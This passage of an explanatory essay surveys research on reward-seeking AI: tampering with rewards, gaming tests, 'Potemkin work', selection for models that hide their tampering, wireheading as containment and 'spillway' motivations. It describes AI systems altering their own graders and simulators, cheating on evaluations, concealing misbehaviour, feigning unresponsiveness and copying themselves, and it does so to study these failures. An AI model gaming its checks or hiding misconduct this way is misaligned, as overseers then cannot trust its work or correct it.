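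Developers could use the last of these in an "honest test", which offers the AI real control over its own training inside an isolated computer. An AI that cares only about its current reward should set the reward to the maximum, even if it knows developers will then not use it. But the AI may suspect a trick and behave well.

The break-in at Hugging Face casts doubt on the second reason, because some of the agents risked their own results to help the others. Those agents may not have been pure reward-seekers, but developers can't count on any agent being one.

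Redwood Research also describes how reward-seekers could still cause a disaster. One copy might pick up an ambitious goal and spread it to others through shared memory. Another AI, or a person trying to seize power, might win them over by promising a large reward later, since anyone can easily satisfy them. And a sufficiently capable AI might conclude that taking control is the most reliable way to get even a modest reward. This last route requires much greater ability than the others, so the argument that reward-seekers are manageable is strongest for those that could not take over anyway.

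### When doing nothing does harm

An AI that stops working usually does less damage than one that works hard towards the wrong goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give this idea a mathematical form. They compare two numbers:

- V₀ is the best result designers can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the world or about what they want.
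- V̄ is the best result they can expect if a highly capable agent maximises a goal that contains no information about what they want.

A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there, illustrates V₀. A superintelligent robot with an arbitrary goal illustrates V̄, because it might make the world uninhabitable for people. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold between the two. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed goal about outcomes will cause a catastrophe unless its designers can specify an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Limiting the agent's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something useful.

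Marklund and colleagues' argument depends heavily on assuming that most possible outcomes are worth almost nothing to people, while the present state of the world is worth a lot. This assumption is plausible for an agent that can change almost anything, but much less so for one that can only move a joystick.

Their main example is an AI that maintains the software of an electricity grid. If it does nothing, the company still has the grid that people ran before. If it tries to minimise recorded outages, it might loosen the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator that is supposed to test its code. The outage count would fall while the risk of a huge blackout rose.

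But the idle AI is harmless only while the company can still run the grid without it. Suppose the company has relied on the AI for five years, has let most of its operators go, and needs the AI to respond to every fault. If the AI finds a way to give itself full marks and stops responding, the company can't simply return to the old grid. People could die in hospitals and cold homes even though the AI had no hostile plan. How bad it gets depends on what the AI was running and how quickly people can replace it. An AI that has stopped caring about anything won't spread to other systems or fight a restart, whereas one that is still planning might do both.

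An AI can also neglect its job while appearing to work, which Redwood Research calls "Potemkin work". A reward-seeker does good work where people can check it and skimps elsewhere. It might write safety research that looks convincing but is wrong, and developers might then rely on it when they build the next AI. This research would protect people no more than an AI that had stopped working, but they wouldn't know it. Redwood Research expects this to hurt safety more than it hurts progress in AI abilities, because developers can measure abilities by running an experiment. If shoddy work slowed AI progress enough, though, people might gain time to do the safety research themselves.

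### What developers' repairs leave behind

A crippled system is usually easy to notice if someone checks its actual work. Looking only at the reward can mislead developers, because in several of the self-grading experiments the reward stayed high or rose while accuracy collapsed. Once developers notice the problem, they can restore an earlier copy and change the reward, and the system won't try to stop them.

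A capable tamperer may be just as obvious at first. METR caught o3 cheating in many runs, and the agents at Hugging Face wrote openly about their plans. Capable systems can, however, learn from a repair how to avoid the next one, or developers can unintentionally select those that already hide their tampering. Suppose a company trains 100 models and tests them all. The numbers are invented:

| Kind of model | Before the tests | Share the tests catch | Left afterwards |
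|---|---|---|---|
| Works as intended | 55 | 0 per cent | 55 |
| Crippled | 20 | 99 per cent | 0.2 |
| Tampers openly | 20 | 80 per cent | 4 |
| Tampers and hides it | 5 | 10 per cent | 4.5 |

The tests cut the share of faulty models from 45 to about 14 per cent. But they remove almost all the crippled models and hardly any of those that hide their tampering, so the share of hidden tamperers rises from 5 to about 7 per cent. So far the company has only discarded the models it caught. If it instead retrains the 16 open tamperers among them, and a quarter of those learn to hide well enough to pass, the number of hidden tamperers almost doubles, from 4.5 to 8.5.

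Redwood Research worries most about this kind of retraining. If developers train an AI on something like the honest test, it may learn not to believe the test. The training may also produce an AI that cares more about staying in use than about its current reward, and will give up reward to avoid notice. A developer who avoids training on the tests will keep finding the problem but won't have fixed it. With competitors close behind, the developer may use an AI that visibly misbehaves, or train away the warning signs and hope the problem is gone.

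Byrnes thinks punishment can't solve the problem, because the AI can't tell a penalty for lying from a penalty for getting caught. He compares the AI to a prisoner whom guards have punished for several escape attempts. If a riot leaves the gates open and a bus is waiting outside, the prisoner will still get on. This comparison may be too pessimistic about current models, because training can change a model's goals, whereas the prisoner wanted freedom before the first punishment. The model that Anthropic trained not to flatter users also tampered less with its reward, though it did not stop completely.

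Byrnes also explains why past repairs may be a poor guide to future ones. When a weak learning method exploits a faulty reward, the model may end up writing "bean bean bean", and developers can prevent this by limiting how much training changes the model. A method powerful enough to invent new plans might exploit the same fault in ways that developers don't notice, and the same limit would also make it useless.

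Nobody knows yet how much harder reward-seekers are to correct. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026) lists this question first. The strongest reason to expect difficulty applies to models that please their graders now to achieve something else later. A model that wants approval for its own sake might be easy to redirect, since developers would only have to change what earns approval.

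### Wireheading on purpose

A 2026 proposal would use wireheading to contain an AI. Its author expects any sufficiently capable AI to discover that it can get reward faster and more reliably from a simulation it builds than from the outside world. The AI would retreat into the simulation and undergo what the author calls "temporal decoupling", in which it stops representing the future. It could then no longer carry out a plan or protect itself. People would know this had happened because the AI would stop responding to sequences of inputs.

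The author admits that current computers offer no way to do this and considers three substitutes. Corrupting the clock would only crash the computer. Making the AI care less about the future would leave it running and responding as usual. Trapping it in a loop of high reward would make it unresponsive but would also give it something very valuable to protect. Wei Dai raised this objection in 2019, and the author has no fully satisfying answer to it. Stretching the AI's sense of time could make the problem worse, because an AI that experienced each tick of the clock as a thousand years would have even more reason to protect the next one.

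The test for containment is also flawed, because people outside can observe only that the AI doesn't answer. The author argues that an AI can't fake this silence and remain dangerous, because faking it requires step-by-step processing. But an AI that ignores its inputs and goes on planning would look the same as a crippled one, much like Lem's machines that played stupid, and it could have copied itself before it fell silent. To tell them apart, people would have to look inside the system, which the test was meant to make unnecessary.

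Other researchers want to keep the AI useful and give its interest in reward a harmless outlet. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) names this outlet after the channel that carries excess water safely past a dam. If faulty rewards are going to teach a model to cheat, developers could prepare it beforehand so that cheating strengthens a mild wish for a good score on the current task, rather than something like a wish for power. They could then easily satisfy that wish when they use the model.

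*Early stage empirical work on spillway motivations* (2026) reports initial results in which this approach reduced cheating after training, even when the training had rewarded cheating. One reader asked for a further comparison to separate the effect of the invented documents used to prepare the model from the effect of its other preparatory training.

Satisfying an AI's wish for reward also has drawbacks. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* compares a reward-seeking AI to a hungry dog, which obeys its trainer for food as long as obedience looks like the best way to get it. If the trainer can't see the dog, or someone has spilled food nearby, hunger makes the dog less helpful. A well-fed dog has less reason to go after the spilled food, but also less reason to do what the trainer asks. Redwood Research expects the same trade-off with AI, and warns that once an AI has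 all the reward it wants, any more ambitious goals it has may influence its behavior more.
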